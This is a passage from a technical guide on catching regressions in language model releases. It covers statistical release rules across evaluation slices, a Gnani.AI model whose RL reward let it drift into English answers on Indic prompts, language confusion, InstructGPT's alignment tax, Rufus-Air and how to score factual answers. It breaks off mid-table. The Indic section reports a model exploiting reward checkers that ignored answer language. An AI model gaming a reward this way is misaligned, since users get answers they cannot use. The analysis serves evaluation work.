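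The type of shrinkage matters too. In the same scenario, *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues, 2024) found that the *ridge* method identified the ineffective subgroup in only 20% of runs, while a method with a *horseshoe prior* did so in 65%. The horseshoe prior pulls small deviations almost to zero but leaves large ones nearly intact. The empirical Bayes formula shrinks large deviations too. If the factual slice's measured win rate collapsed to 20%, the formula with *A* at 25 would give an estimate of 37%.

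In a lymphoma trial of 1,202 patients, the raw estimate for the low-risk group was that the new treatment raised the rate of relapse or death by 17%, with an interval from a 37% reduction to more than a doubling. Every shrinkage method in the 2026 study turned this into an apparent benefit, with reductions of between 11% and 32%. The data aren't enough to tell whether shrinkage corrected a chance result or hid a real harm. Wolbers and colleagues recommend showing shrunken estimates alongside the usual ones, and a team can do the same with its slice results.

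Using shrinkage to justify releasing a model is riskier. If the formula sets the spread between slices at only 2 points, a slice with no prompts gets an estimate of 50%, with a 95% lower bound of about 47%. This untested slice would pass a rule that allows a 5-point loss.

### Choosing a release rule

A release rule sets in advance which slice results block a model. The simplest kind blocks the model if any slice shows a statistically significant drop. In the running example, an uncorrected 5% test flags coding and blocks the release, but a test with a Bonferroni correction flags nothing, so the model is released.

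Under this rule, a slice with few prompts can rarely block a release. If coding had 50 prompts instead of 150, the same 42% win rate would pass. Correcting for many slices makes the rule even more lenient. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that is 20 points worse, where the permitted loss is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. A rule that blocks only when the loss is statistically significantly greater than 5 points would release this model 56% of the time.

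The alternative is a *non-inferiority test*, which requires proof that any loss is small. The team sets a margin for each slice, such as 5 points, and releases the model only if the lower confidence bound for every slice is above 50% minus that margin. This reduces the 20-points-worse model's chance of release to less than 0.1%. In a harder test with 32 slices, the loss on one slice exceeded its limit by only a tenth. The significant-harm rule released the model in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority rule in 2.6%. The 99.7% figure overstates the practical danger because the loss was so close to the limit.

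A non-inferiority rule that requires every slice to pass doesn't need to divide the 5% among the slices. A harmful model can be released only if the slice it harms passes its test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. The tests on other slices can only make release less likely.

The drawback is that good models fail too. If two models are equally good, a slice needs about 620 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin. With 20 independent slices, each at 80%, all of them pass only about 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues saw an extreme version of this when they trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Further training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, but none of the updated candidates they tested passed. They had allowed a 3-point loss on each digit but had only about 36 test images per digit. With that many images, their method has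 a margin of error of 41 points at the 5% level, so no realistic improvement could have passed.

In the running example, the 95% lower bounds are 57% for chat, about 36% for coding and for non-English prompts, and 29% for factual questions. With a 5-point margin, only chat passes. The factual slice would need a margin of more than 21 points to pass, which would give users little protection from regressions.

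A team can also try to protect the worst slice directly, for example by blocking any model whose lowest win rate is below 45%. This rule blocks the running example, where the factual slice is at 40% and the coding and non-English slices are also below 45%. But the lowest of many noisy results is usually low by chance. With 20 unchanged slices of 100 prompts each, at least one will have a measured win rate below 45% about 95% of the time. Small slices, which could hardly block a model under the significant-drop rule, now block most models. Using the shrunken win rates makes blocking by chance less likely, and the running example then passes narrowly, with coding at 45.1%.

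These rules account for the harm a loss would do only through the margins the team sets. A rule can instead weight the slices by harm. Suppose the team counts each coding or non-English prompt twice as much as a chat prompt, and each factual prompt five times as much. The weighted win rate is then 50.6%, with a 95% margin of error of 3.6 points. The model narrowly passes if the rule requires a win rate of 50%, but it would fail if factual prompts counted seven times as much as chat prompts. Weighting makes the team state its priorities, but a large enough gain in chat can still outweigh a loss on factual questions.

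| Rule | Running example | Slices that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Block on a significant drop, uncorrected | Blocked | Coding |
| Block on a significant drop, Bonferroni | Released | None flagged |
| Require proof that no drop exceeds 5 points | Blocked | Coding, non-English, factual |
| Block if any measured win rate is below 45% | Blocked | Coding, non-English, factual |
| Block if any shrunken win rate is below 45% | Released | Coding, at 45.1% |
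| Require a harm-weighted win rate of at least 50% | Released | Chat outweighs the rest |

Three of the rules allow the release and three block it on the same 1,000 judgements, so a team that picks its rule after seeing the results can get either answer. The team also needs to limit losses across releases, because if every new model may lose 5 points against its predecessor, a slice can decline a long way without any release breaking the rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing each release with a fixed older model, or setting a total allowance for losses across releases.

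A team might also set different rules for different slices, requiring non-inferiority for the few where a loss would do serious harm and using a significance test followed by a retest for the rest. If factual questions are in the protected group with a 10-point margin, the running example's 50 prompts are too few, and the old model stays in use while the team collects more. On 250 fresh questions, a win rate of 48% would pass, with a lower bound of about 43%. If the win rate were 40%, the lower bound would be about 35%, so the new model would fail, and the larger sample would provide enough evidence to call the result a regression.

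## Losses in other languages behind gains in English

A model can improve in English while getting worse in other languages. In *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning*, Raj, Maan and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which even a combined score for the other languages would have risen despite the losses. Their company, Gnani.AI, built the model for English and eight Indian, or "Indic", languages: Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. The model has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token.

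Gnani.AI fine-tuned the model on examples that were 64% English and 36% Indic, then started two separate reinforcement learning runs from the same checkpoint. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on both runs, but it is a technical report from the same company, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Gains on 28 benchmarks, losses on six

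The first run, which produced the model Gnani.AI released, used GRPO with 16 answers per prompt on four kinds of task: maths problems, data in a required JSON format, office tasks with software tools, and multiple-choice questions. Raj and colleagues then tested the starting checkpoint and the released model on 34 benchmarks with the same settings. F1 here measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer.

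| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.69 | 84.76 | +36.07 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions in English) | 66.36 | 82.81 | +16.45 |
| XQuAD, English (questions about a passage, F1) | 67.15 | 78.86 | +11.71 |
| XQuAD-Indic (F1) | 36.51 | 17.19 | −19.32 |
| IndicQA (questions about a passage, F1) | 26.36 | 17.72 | −8.64 |
| IFEval-Hindi | 52.71 | 50.59 | −2.12 |
| IndicIFEval, translated prompts | 37.51 | 49.87 | +12.36 |
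| IndicIFEval, native prompts | 40.52 | 33.05 | −7.47 |

The other two declines were 0.12 points on a coding test and 3.6 points on BBQ's ambiguous questions. Averaging one score per benchmark gives an overall gain of 9 to 10 points, depending on which score is used for the passage questions. Nine of the 13 Indic benchmarks improved, and the average gain across all 13 was 6 to 8 points. A team with a single Indic slice would therefore have seen progress. It would have needed a separate slice for questions about a passage in an Indian language to find the loss.

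The fall on IFEval-Hindi may be due to chance. The published percentages fit a set of 848 prompts, so the fall of 2.12 points would be a difference of 18 prompts. The standard error would be about 1.7 points, using the shortcut in the section on sample size. The fall on XQuAD-Indic is far too large to come from the choice of questions, because the benchmark has 1,190 questions in each language.

### Indic questions, English answers

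In XQuAD-Indic, the passage, question and reference answer are all in the same Indian language, so a correct answer in English scores close to zero. Across the model's eight Indic languages, the average share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, and F1 fell from 40.4 to 16.6. The 19.32-point fall in the table covers a wider set of languages, including some the model was not trained on.

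Neither document gives the share of English answers for each language. But if the average over eight languages is 91.7%, the model must have answered at least a third of the questions for each language in English. On IndicQA, the share of English answers rose from 9.5% to 73.0%.

Correct answers buried in longer sentences could also have lowered the scores. Raj and colleagues checked this with a more tolerant grader, and F1 moved by no more than 0.24 points. In the technical report, Raj and colleagues also looked separately at the answers that were still in the right script:

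| | XQuAD-Indic, before | XQuAD-Indic, after | IndicQA, before | IndicQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the right script | 89.9% | 5.4% | 86.9% | 24.3% |
| F1 of those answers | 37.7 | 61.2 | 27.0 | 50.5 |

The model wrote far fewer answers in the right script, but those answers were better. A change in the form of its answers also accounts for most of its MATH gain, as an earlier section described. The table doesn't prove that the model still reads Indic passages as well as before, because it may have used the right script mainly on easy questions.

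Two other results suggest that the released model can still read and write Indic languages. On a separate set of IndicQA questions, laid out as text to complete, it scored 60.5, against 54.3 before fine-tuning. It also gained 27.9 points on XorQA-Indic, which has English passages but Indic questions and answers, and it could hardly have done so by answering everything in English. A smaller loss of reading ability is still possible, and bilingual graders could check for one by marking the English answers for meaning.

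The choice of score also affects how visible the loss is. On IndicQA, F1 fell by 8.64 points, but the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell by only 0.55 points because the starting model had few exact matches to lose.

### How the reward could favour English

No part of the first run's reward checked the language or script of an answer. Under GRPO, even a small and accidental advantage for English can then change what the model does. Each answer's *advantage* determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely. In this run it was

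$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_{-i}}{\sigma + 10^{-6}},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\mu_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt.

Suppose the model answers a Hindi request eight times in English and eight times in Hindi. If every English answer earns a reward of 0.70 and every Hindi answer 0.50, their advantages are about +1 and −1, so training makes English more likely. Dividing by the rewards' standard deviation cancels the size of the gap, so if every English answer earned 0.51 instead, the advantages would be about the same and could push the model toward English just as strongly.

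Raj and colleagues looked for such a gap in answers from early in the run. On the 1,148 prompts that had received both Latin-script and Indic-script answers, the Latin-script answers scored 0.168 higher on average, with a 95% interval from 0.149 to 0.187.

| Task | Share of the 1,148 prompts | Extra reward for Latin script |
|---|---|---|
| JSON format | 43.4% | +0.259 |
| Office tasks with tools | 19.3% | +0.248 |
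| Multiple choice | 7.5% | +0.103 |
| Maths | 29.8% | +0.001 |

The first two tasks account for 95% of the gap. Their checkers can accept an answer made up of numbers and function names, with no Indic text. None of the four rewarded tasks required answering questions about a passage, so the model seems to have applied behavior it learned on them to an unrewarded task.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. The answers differed in content as well as script, so content may account for part of the gap. The 0.168 figure excludes answers with fewer than 20 letters, and including them reduces it to 0.066. Nobody has rerun the training with the gap removed to see whether the model keeps answering in Indic languages.

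### Translated and native instructions

IndicIFEval has two sets of prompts. One contains translations of the English IFEval prompts. The other contains instructions that a model wrote, each based on a checkable property of a document originally written in an Indian language. The released model gained 12.36 points on the translated prompts and lost 7.47 on the native ones. An equally weighted average of the two sets would show a gain of 2.4 points.

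The translated prompts contain the same requests as the English prompts, on which the model gained 16.45 points. Its better instruction following in English apparently carried over to the translations. These results provide little evidence about requests that start from Indian-language material.

The native loss is much less certain than the translated gain. Gnani.AI tested the released model on the native prompts in three rounds and got 28.66, 33.05 and 63.88. The starting model scored 40.52, so these results would mean anything from a 12-point loss to a 23-point gain. Raj and colleagues use 33.05 because it comes from the round with matching settings for both models, and they can't explain the spread. The model answered in Indic script 5.4% of the time in the lowest-scoring round and 54.2% in the highest, so the test setup may have influenced the language of its answers. On the translated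 prompts, the two recorded scores were much closer, at 47.45 and 49.87.

### A repair with losses elsewhere

For the second run, Gnani.AI returned to the starting checkpoint, added an Indic instruction-following task and changed the reward to

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{lang}} - 0.3\,R_{\text{rep}} .$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is the share of an instruction's requirements that the answer meets, $R_{\text{lang}}$ is the share of the answer's words that are in the requested script, and $R_{\text{rep}}$ penalises repetition. $R_{\text{lang}}$ doesn't cover the model's reasoning, so the model can think in English and answer in Tamil. The run also set a minimum of 0.05 on the number it divided advantages by. In the example with rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, this minimum would make the advantages about a tenth as large.

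About 10% of the prompts were in English, with Latin script as the target. Gnani.AI included them because earlier training, which used only Indic prompts and rewarded Indic script, had taught the model to answer English prompts in Indic scripts.

| Benchmark | Starting model | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD-Indic (F1) | 36.5 | 17.2 | 50.4 |
| IndicQA (exact match) | 12.8 | 12.2 | 23.5 |
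| IFEval-Hindi | 52.7 | 50.6 | 72.3 |
| IndicIFEval, native | 40.5 | 33.1 | 60.0 |
| MATH | 48.7 | 84.8 | 86.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.7 | 77.3 | 63.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 51.4 | 61.3 | 48.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 72.9 | 74.4 | 65.4 |

In the second run, all four Indic benchmarks that fell in the first run ended above their starting level. But the second run scored 13.9 points lower than the first on MMLU-Pro and 13.1 points lower on LiveCodeBench, leaving both scores slightly below the starting model's.

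These differences don't show up in the average. Over 33 metrics, both runs average 66.1%, differing by less than a hundredth of a point. Of the 34 benchmarks, the second run did better on 12 and worse on 22. Five of those 22 are Indic, including a 7-point loss on IndicMMLU-Pro, so the second run didn't simply give up performance in English for gains in Indian languages.

The tasks, the reward and the number of answers per prompt all changed together, so the repairs and losses can't be traced to any one change. Gnani.AI ran each setup with only one random seed, so repeating either run could give different results. Raj and colleagues give no intervals for individual questions and don't break their multi-language benchmarks down by language.

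On the translated instructions, accuracy rose from 37.5% for the starting model to 63.3% for the second run, while the share of answers in the right script fell from 95.1% to 84.6%. This can happen because a program that counts words or paragraphs can pass an answer in the wrong script. Raj and colleagues also found that the model relied on the prompt naming the language. After training, the share of answers in the right script rose from 38.4% to 90.5% for prompts that asked for Hindi, but stayed near zero for prompts that only implied it. Someone who writes in Hindi has little reason to add "answer in Hindi", so a language slice needs plenty of prompts that don't name the language.

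The second run also gave the model a new habit of making one tool call and stopping. On a test of tool use, its total score fell only from 53.8 to 51.2, but its scores in the four categories that require two calls at once fell from 69.5–80 to almost zero. When given another turn, it made the missing call in 95 of 96 cases. The habit probably came from its training tasks, which had always allowed only one action per turn.

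Training can also make a model less likely to answer in English when it should. In a third experiment, Raj and colleagues further trained the second run's model against a judge model that had learned from Indic preference data. Translation scores fell by 17 points. On translation into English, the share of answers in the right script dropped from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the Indic text instead. They then trained it to match the next-token probabilities of the model from before the judge training. This recovered 81% of the loss across six damaged benchmarks, including nearly all of the translation loss.

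### Language confusion and preference tuning

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *language confusion* for answers that are wholly or partly in a language the user didn't want. Its benchmark covers 15 languages. It has 2,600 same-language prompts, where the reply should be in the prompt's language, and 4,500 cross-language prompts, which ask in English for an answer in another language.

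They measured two pass rates. An answer passes at line level if every line is in the right language. Of the answers that pass, those without stray foreign words also pass at word level. For languages in other scripts, these are mostly English words. Starting from one base model, Cohere's Command R, they compared English-only training with training that included other languages:

| Training | Same-language, lines | Same-language, words | Cross-language, lines | Cross-language, words |
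|---|---|---|---|---|
| English fine-tuning | 77.8% | 96.2% | 78.3% | 91.7% |
| + English preference tuning | 74.3% | 90.9% | 85.7% | 87.4% |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 98.3% | 95.5% | 78.2% | 90.0% |
| + multilingual preference tuning | 98.9% | 93.4% | 89.4% | 86.9% |

Preference tuning led to more stray words in all four comparisons. It worsened line-level results only when the tuning was in English and the prompts were same-language. It improved them on cross-language prompts, perhaps because those prompts test whether a model obeys an English instruction such as "Reply in French".

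The average fall of 3.5 points at line level includes larger falls in some languages. After English preference tuning, the pass rate fell from 59.6% to 46.0% in Hindi and from 64.0% to 51.0% in Turkish, though each figure is based on only about 100 prompts. Spanish rose slightly, and English stayed at 100%, so testing only in English would not have revealed the losses.

The cause of the stray words is unclear. Marchisio and colleagues hypothesize that preference tuning may lower the probability of the words it trains on, which would make rare and foreign words relatively more likely, but they leave this for others to test.

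Fine-tuning data made a much bigger difference than preference tuning. When just 10% of the fine-tuning examples were in languages other than English, the line-level pass rate on same-language prompts rose from 77.8% to 98.3%. Meta's models show a similar contrast, with Llama 3 70B passing 46.0% of the time after instruction tuning and Llama 3.1 70B passing 99.0%. But good multilingual fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that a model will keep answering in the right language. Indic examples made up 36% of the fine-tuning data for Gnani.AI's model, and it still switched to English after 40 steps of reinforcement learning.

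A later study, *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025), looked for where in a model the switch happens. On the same-language prompts, Llama 3 8B had a line-level pass rate of 99.5% in English but averaged 36.5% over all 15 languages, while a version with multilingual tuning averaged 96.8%. The study then examined which words each layer favoured. English words dominated in the middle layers, whichever language the answer ended up in. The last few layers moved to the user's language when the answer came out correctly and stayed with English when it didn't.

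Nie and colleagues also replaced the first wrong-language token in each failed answer with the token the multilingual version would have produced, and let the original model continue. The pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, so the model could often finish the answer in the right language once that token was corrected. This fits the evidence that Gnani.AI's model had changed more in which language it used than in its ability, although Llama 3 8B was trained very differently.

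### Preference training that carries over

Preference training in one language can also improve others. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, started from Aya 23 8B, a model already fine-tuned in 23 languages. They trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO) on a fixed set of answer pairs, and with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method, using a reward model. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model with the original. The study reports wins and losses separately, and counting ties as half gives these win rates:

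| Preference data | English, DPO | English, RLOO | 23 languages, DPO | 23 languages, RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | 59.3% | 54.5% | 51.4% | 53.8% |
| 5 languages, 50,000 prompts | 61.0% | 62.5% | 52.4% | 59.3% |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 54.0% | 58.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 63.3% | 59.0% | 55.6% | 58.2% |

English-only training carried over weakly to the 22 other languages, with win rates of 51.0% for DPO and 53.5% for RLOO. Training in five languages carried over much better with RLOO, which reached a 59.7% win rate on the 18 languages that weren't in the training data. DPO reached only 51.9% on those languages.

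Under RLOO, training on five languages instead of English alone also raised the English win rate, from 54.5% to 62.5%, although the number of English prompts fell from 50,000 to 10,000. With DPO, spreading the same 50,000 prompts over 23 languages reduced the English win rate from 59.3% to 54.0%. If ties count as half a win, the five-language DPO mix did slightly better than English alone, so Dang and colleagues' description of English as losing steadily under DPO as languages are added is true only of the win rate. The English test had 200 prompts, so differences of four or five points could easily be chance, and even the 8-point gain isn't certain.

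The test prompts were translated from English, so these win rates don't cover requests originally written in other languages. The figures for unseen languages are also averages, so performance in some of those languages could have got worse.

### When English-centred training does harm

Whether anything in training penalises the wrong language probably explains the difference between these outcomes better than the amount of English does. Dang and colleagues used a reward model that scored whole answers and agreed with GPT-4 Turbo about as often across the 23 languages (87.3%) as in English (87.9%). Gnani.AI's checkers for JSON and tool calls could give full marks without checking any Hindi text. The two projects also differed in their models, tasks and methods, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

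The kind of answer a language slice asks for also matters. Gnani.AI's first run improved scores on maths problems in Indian languages by 5.0 points and on IndicMMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, by 21.8. A number or an option letter is the same in any language, so these scores can rise even if the model has stopped writing in the user's language. Translation and translated instructions also improved, so longer answers don't always get worse. But a language slice of only maths and multiple-choice questions could not have revealed the switch to English, however many prompts it had.

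Gains from English-centred training are therefore most likely to carry over to other languages when the model already writes them well and the reward depends on the whole answer, including its language. The training is most likely to do harm when a program rewards only the parts of an answer that look the same in every language. A team using such a reward can check the language or script of every answer and report the pass rate beside each slice's score. Unlike judging quality, this check takes little enough compute to run on every checkpoint, and it would have caught the jump from 8.7% to 91.7% while Gnani.AI could still change the reward.

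## Losses in coding, factual accuracy and writing behind higher preference scores

A model can also gain on some tasks and lose on others in a single language. The best-known example is InstructGPT, one of the first large models trained on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained it from GPT-3. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but the training also lowered scores on several public benchmarks until the team changed its method. They called this loss an *alignment tax*, meaning the ability a model loses when it is trained to do what people want. They worried that a high tax would encourage people to use more capable models without this training.

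### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

These results are for the largest models (175 billion parameters), with a few solved examples in each prompt. The last column shows the method OpenAI adopted.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Preference training | Preference training plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage, F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC (a conversation about a passage, F1) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
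| DROP (counting and comparing facts in a passage, F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 79.8% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| SST (positive or negative reviews) | 94.4% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| RTE (whether a conclusion follows) | 61.4% | 71.1% | 76.5% |

In the first five rows, the model writes its own answer, and preference training lowered every score by 7 to 18 points. In the last three, it picks from fixed options, and one score fell slightly, one stayed the same and one rose. Part of the drop may therefore come from a change in how the model writes. The scoring cut each answer off at the first line break, and F1 penalises extra words, so a correct answer in a chatty sentence would lose marks. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the drop reflects this or a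 real loss of reading ability.

The overall preference score showed almost no sign of the problem. Mixing in pretraining text raised the SQuAD score by 18 points but barely changed which answers people preferred. One likely reason is that only about 18% of the requests from OpenAI's customers were classification or question answering, while 57% were open-ended writing and brainstorming. A 10-point fall in win rate on that 18% would lower the overall win rate by only 1.8 points.

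### Why the KL penalty did not prevent it

InstructGPT's training already included a KL penalty for drifting away from the starting model. To reduce the tax, Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewards the policy for predicting text from GPT-3's original training data:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right].$$

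Here *r* is the reward, β the weight of the penalty and γ the weight of the new term. They set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every answer scored in reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time.

A stronger KL penalty would have been simpler, but it didn't work. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β to 100 times its default never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. A plausible explanation is that the penalty measures drift only on the prompts used for reinforcement learning. If few of those prompts involve translation, the policy can get worse at translating with little increase in the penalty. Pretraining text covers far more kinds of material than those prompts do.

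γ was chosen using results on SQuAD and DROP, so recovery on those two benchmarks is weak evidence that the remedy works generally. Translation is a better test because it wasn't used to choose γ, and its score recovered about three quarters of what it had lost. The recovery on SQuAD and DROP also did not last when the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained for twice as long. Its scores on both started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

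Supervised fine-tuning caused some of the losses too. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, a model with supervised fine-tuning alone scored 15.8, and the model with preference training scored 13.1. A comparison of only the first and last models would blame preference training for the whole 14 points. (The supervised model isn't the exact starting point of the preference training, which began from a similar model with less fine-tuning, so the split is approximate.)

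### How the tax grows during training

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured losses relative to the model at the start of preference training, so they exclude any damage from supervised fine-tuning. In each of ten training rounds, OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts. A reward model scored the answers, and OpenLLaMA-3B was then trained to imitate the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

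As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and translation fell throughout, while scores on common-sense questions rose and then fell. A team that tracked only common-sense questions would have seen an improvement at first and kept training while the other two scores got worse. No checkpoint could have avoided every loss without giving up most of the gain in reward.

They then compared several remedies, including stopping early, penalising changes to the model's weights and training only a small number of added weights. All of them reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. The best trade-off usually came from *model averaging*, which mixes the weights from before and after preference training:

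$$\theta_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

This needs no further training, so a team can try many values of α and measure every slice at each one. A refined version uses different values of α for the lower, middle and upper layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model, it gave these results:

| | Trained model | Averaged model |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 | 8.10% | 9.32% |
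| Reading comprehension (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 |
| Common sense | 66.34% | 66.55% |
| French to English (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 |

The higher win rate could easily be chance, because the prompts come from AlpacaEval, which has only 805. A second model gained just 0.2 points in win rate. Lin and colleagues recommend setting α to 0.2 and report that this does not lower the reward. Read literally, their formula then gives the trained weights only a fifth of the mix, which seems surprisingly little for a model that keeps all its gains.

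A remedy can protect the slices a team measures but not the others. When the researchers used labelled reading-comprehension data to choose the mix for each layer, the method did poorly on common sense. InstructGPT's remedy of adding pretraining text was also uneven in their tests, beating model averaging on reading comprehension but doing worse on common sense and translation. They suggest that the added text, a tiny sample of the original 1.2 trillion tokens, contained too little material for some abilities.

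### Rufus-Air: two bad trials and a better run

A recent case from Amazon shows how much the choice of training prompts can matter. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes training an open model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages. The earlier stages covered reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use. The last stage used a reward model's scores to train the model, and aimed to make its answers more concise, helpful and harmless.

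They first tried different sets of prompts for this last stage:

| Prompts | Reported result |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, unfiltered | Noticeable losses, mostly in coding and instruction following |
| HelpSteer3 | Reward rose slowly; scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse |
| HH-RLHF, filtered (the released model) | Arena-Hard v2 win rate up 5.99 points on hard prompts and 14.41 on creative writing |

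HH-RLHF and HelpSteer3 are public sets of prompts with pairs of better and worse answers. The filter removed examples whose recorded answers were missing, empty or otherwise degenerate, cutting HH-RLHF from 112,052 examples to 75,815. It isn't obvious why this should protect coding, because training used only the prompts and the policy wrote new answers to them. Perhaps the bad answers tended to come with broken prompts, which would make the reward model's scores arbitrary. The released run also penalized long answers and stopped at step 29. If the trials differed in either respect, the filter may not explain all of the improvement. Chang and colleagues give no figures for the losses in the trials, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

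With HelpSteer3, they blame the reward model, which could not reliably score answers to such varied and complex prompts. The problem did not show up in a check before training, where the reward model separated better recorded answers from worse ones by a wider margin in HelpSteer3 than in HH-RLHF. It appeared when the reward model scored the policy's own answers during training.

During the released run, they report that the monitored benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points:

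| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFBench (instruction following) | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 85.0 | 83.75 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 90.0 | 90.0 |

In the trials, the team had already seen losses in coding, science and instruction following, but the list has no coding or science benchmark, so it could detect only the loss in instruction following. Its two competition maths tests, with 30 problems each, add little because none of the trial losses were in maths. The scores also vary between test runs. The same final model scored 80.7 on IFBench here and 76.9 in the main results, a bigger difference than any change in the table.

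Other results suggest that coding and science suffered no large loss. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the model scored 76.4 three stages before the end and 75.6 at the end. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 75.6 two stages before the end and 76.4 at the end, though the test conditions differed. On SWE-bench Verified, its score fell from 67.8 to 65.6 over the last two stages, with no measurement in between. That drop is 11 of 500 tasks and could be chance.

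Chang and colleagues also decline to attribute a fall on Seal-0, a set of factual questions that require searching the web, to any one stage. However, they measured it immediately before and after the last stage, preference training, and the score fell from 54.0 to 51.4. Seal-0 has 111 questions, so the fall is about three questions. That doesn't establish a regression, but it would justify a retest.

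### Wrong answers and attempted answers

Results on factual slices depend partly on how often a model declines to answer. A model that attempts more questions can give more right answers and more wrong ones, even if its knowledge hasn't changed. Suppose the old model attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 48 right, and the new one attempts 90 and gets 72 right. Both are right on 80% of their attempts, but wrong answers rise from 12 to 18, so whether a team sees a gain or a loss depends on whether it counts right answers or wrong ones.

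A factual slice should therefore report three shares: right, wrong and not answered. If *a* is the share of questions attempted and *p* the accuracy on those attempts, the change in the share of wrong answers splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{wrong}} = (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}})(1 - p_{\text{old}}) + a_{\text{new}}(p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}}).$$

The left-hand part comes from attempting more questions and is 6 points in the example. The right-hand part comes from being less accurate on the questions attempted and is zero in the example.

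Ouyang and colleagues published enough detail to apply this to InstructGPT. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tempt people to repeat common myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In one version of the test, each prompt included solved examples and told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. Automatic graders recorded which answers were true and which were both true and informative. This gives three shares for each of the largest models:

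| Model | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 24.2% | 19.6% | 56.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.6% | 64.6% | 14.8% |
| Preference training | 58.8% | 35.6% | 5.6% |
| Preference training plus pretraining text | 31.5% | 29.5% | 39.0% |

If the uninformative answers count as not attempted, supervised fine-tuning made the model attempt fewer questions but answer them more accurately. It still gave fewer useful answers than GPT-3. The preference-trained model attempted far more questions than the supervised model. By the formula, the extra attempts would have added 12 points of false answers at the supervised model's accuracy, but better accuracy removed 21 points, so the share of false answers fell by 9 points.

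The last row is more troubling because adding pretraining text, which had repaired the losses in reading comprehension and translation, raised the share of false answers from 5.6% to 39.0%. Almost all of this rise came from a drop in the accuracy of attempted answers, from 91% to 45%, rather than from more attempts. Without the prompt's instruction to hold back, the share of false answers rose only from 24.5% to 28.8%. Both versions were still more truthful than GPT-3, so comparing InstructGPT only with GPT-3 would have shown an improvement and missed the increase in false answers from adding pretraining text.

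TruthfulQA is also narrow. It measures resistance to popular errors, so a model could do well on it and still forget the dates and names that people look up. Accuracy on attempted questions can also fall even if a model has forgotten nothing, because when it starts attempting more questions, the new ones are probably harder. Comparing the two models on questions that both attempted reduces this problem.

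If a judge prefers a confident answer to "I don't know" and can't tell that the answer is false, the model that guesses more will win more comparisons. On the factual slice in the running example, the new model's 40% win rate could come from more false answers, more refusals to answer or a less appealing style. The team would need to check the answers against references to find out which.

### Writing

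Writing can suffer because a developer gives it a low priority. In January 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had "screwed up" the writing in GPT-5.2 by putting most of its effort into reasoning and coding. He didn't suggest that OpenAI's tests had missed the problem, as they had in the GPT-4o sycophancy case in the next section, and he didn't say how much worse the writing was. A writing slice can show a team how much such a choice hurts the writing, but the team still has to decide whether to accept the loss.

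Rufus-Air's results put numbers on a similar imbalance. GLM-4.5-Air, another model trained from the same base, provides a comparison. The figures are win rates on Arena-Hard v2 against an older GPT-4 model, with a version of Claude as the judge:

| Model | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
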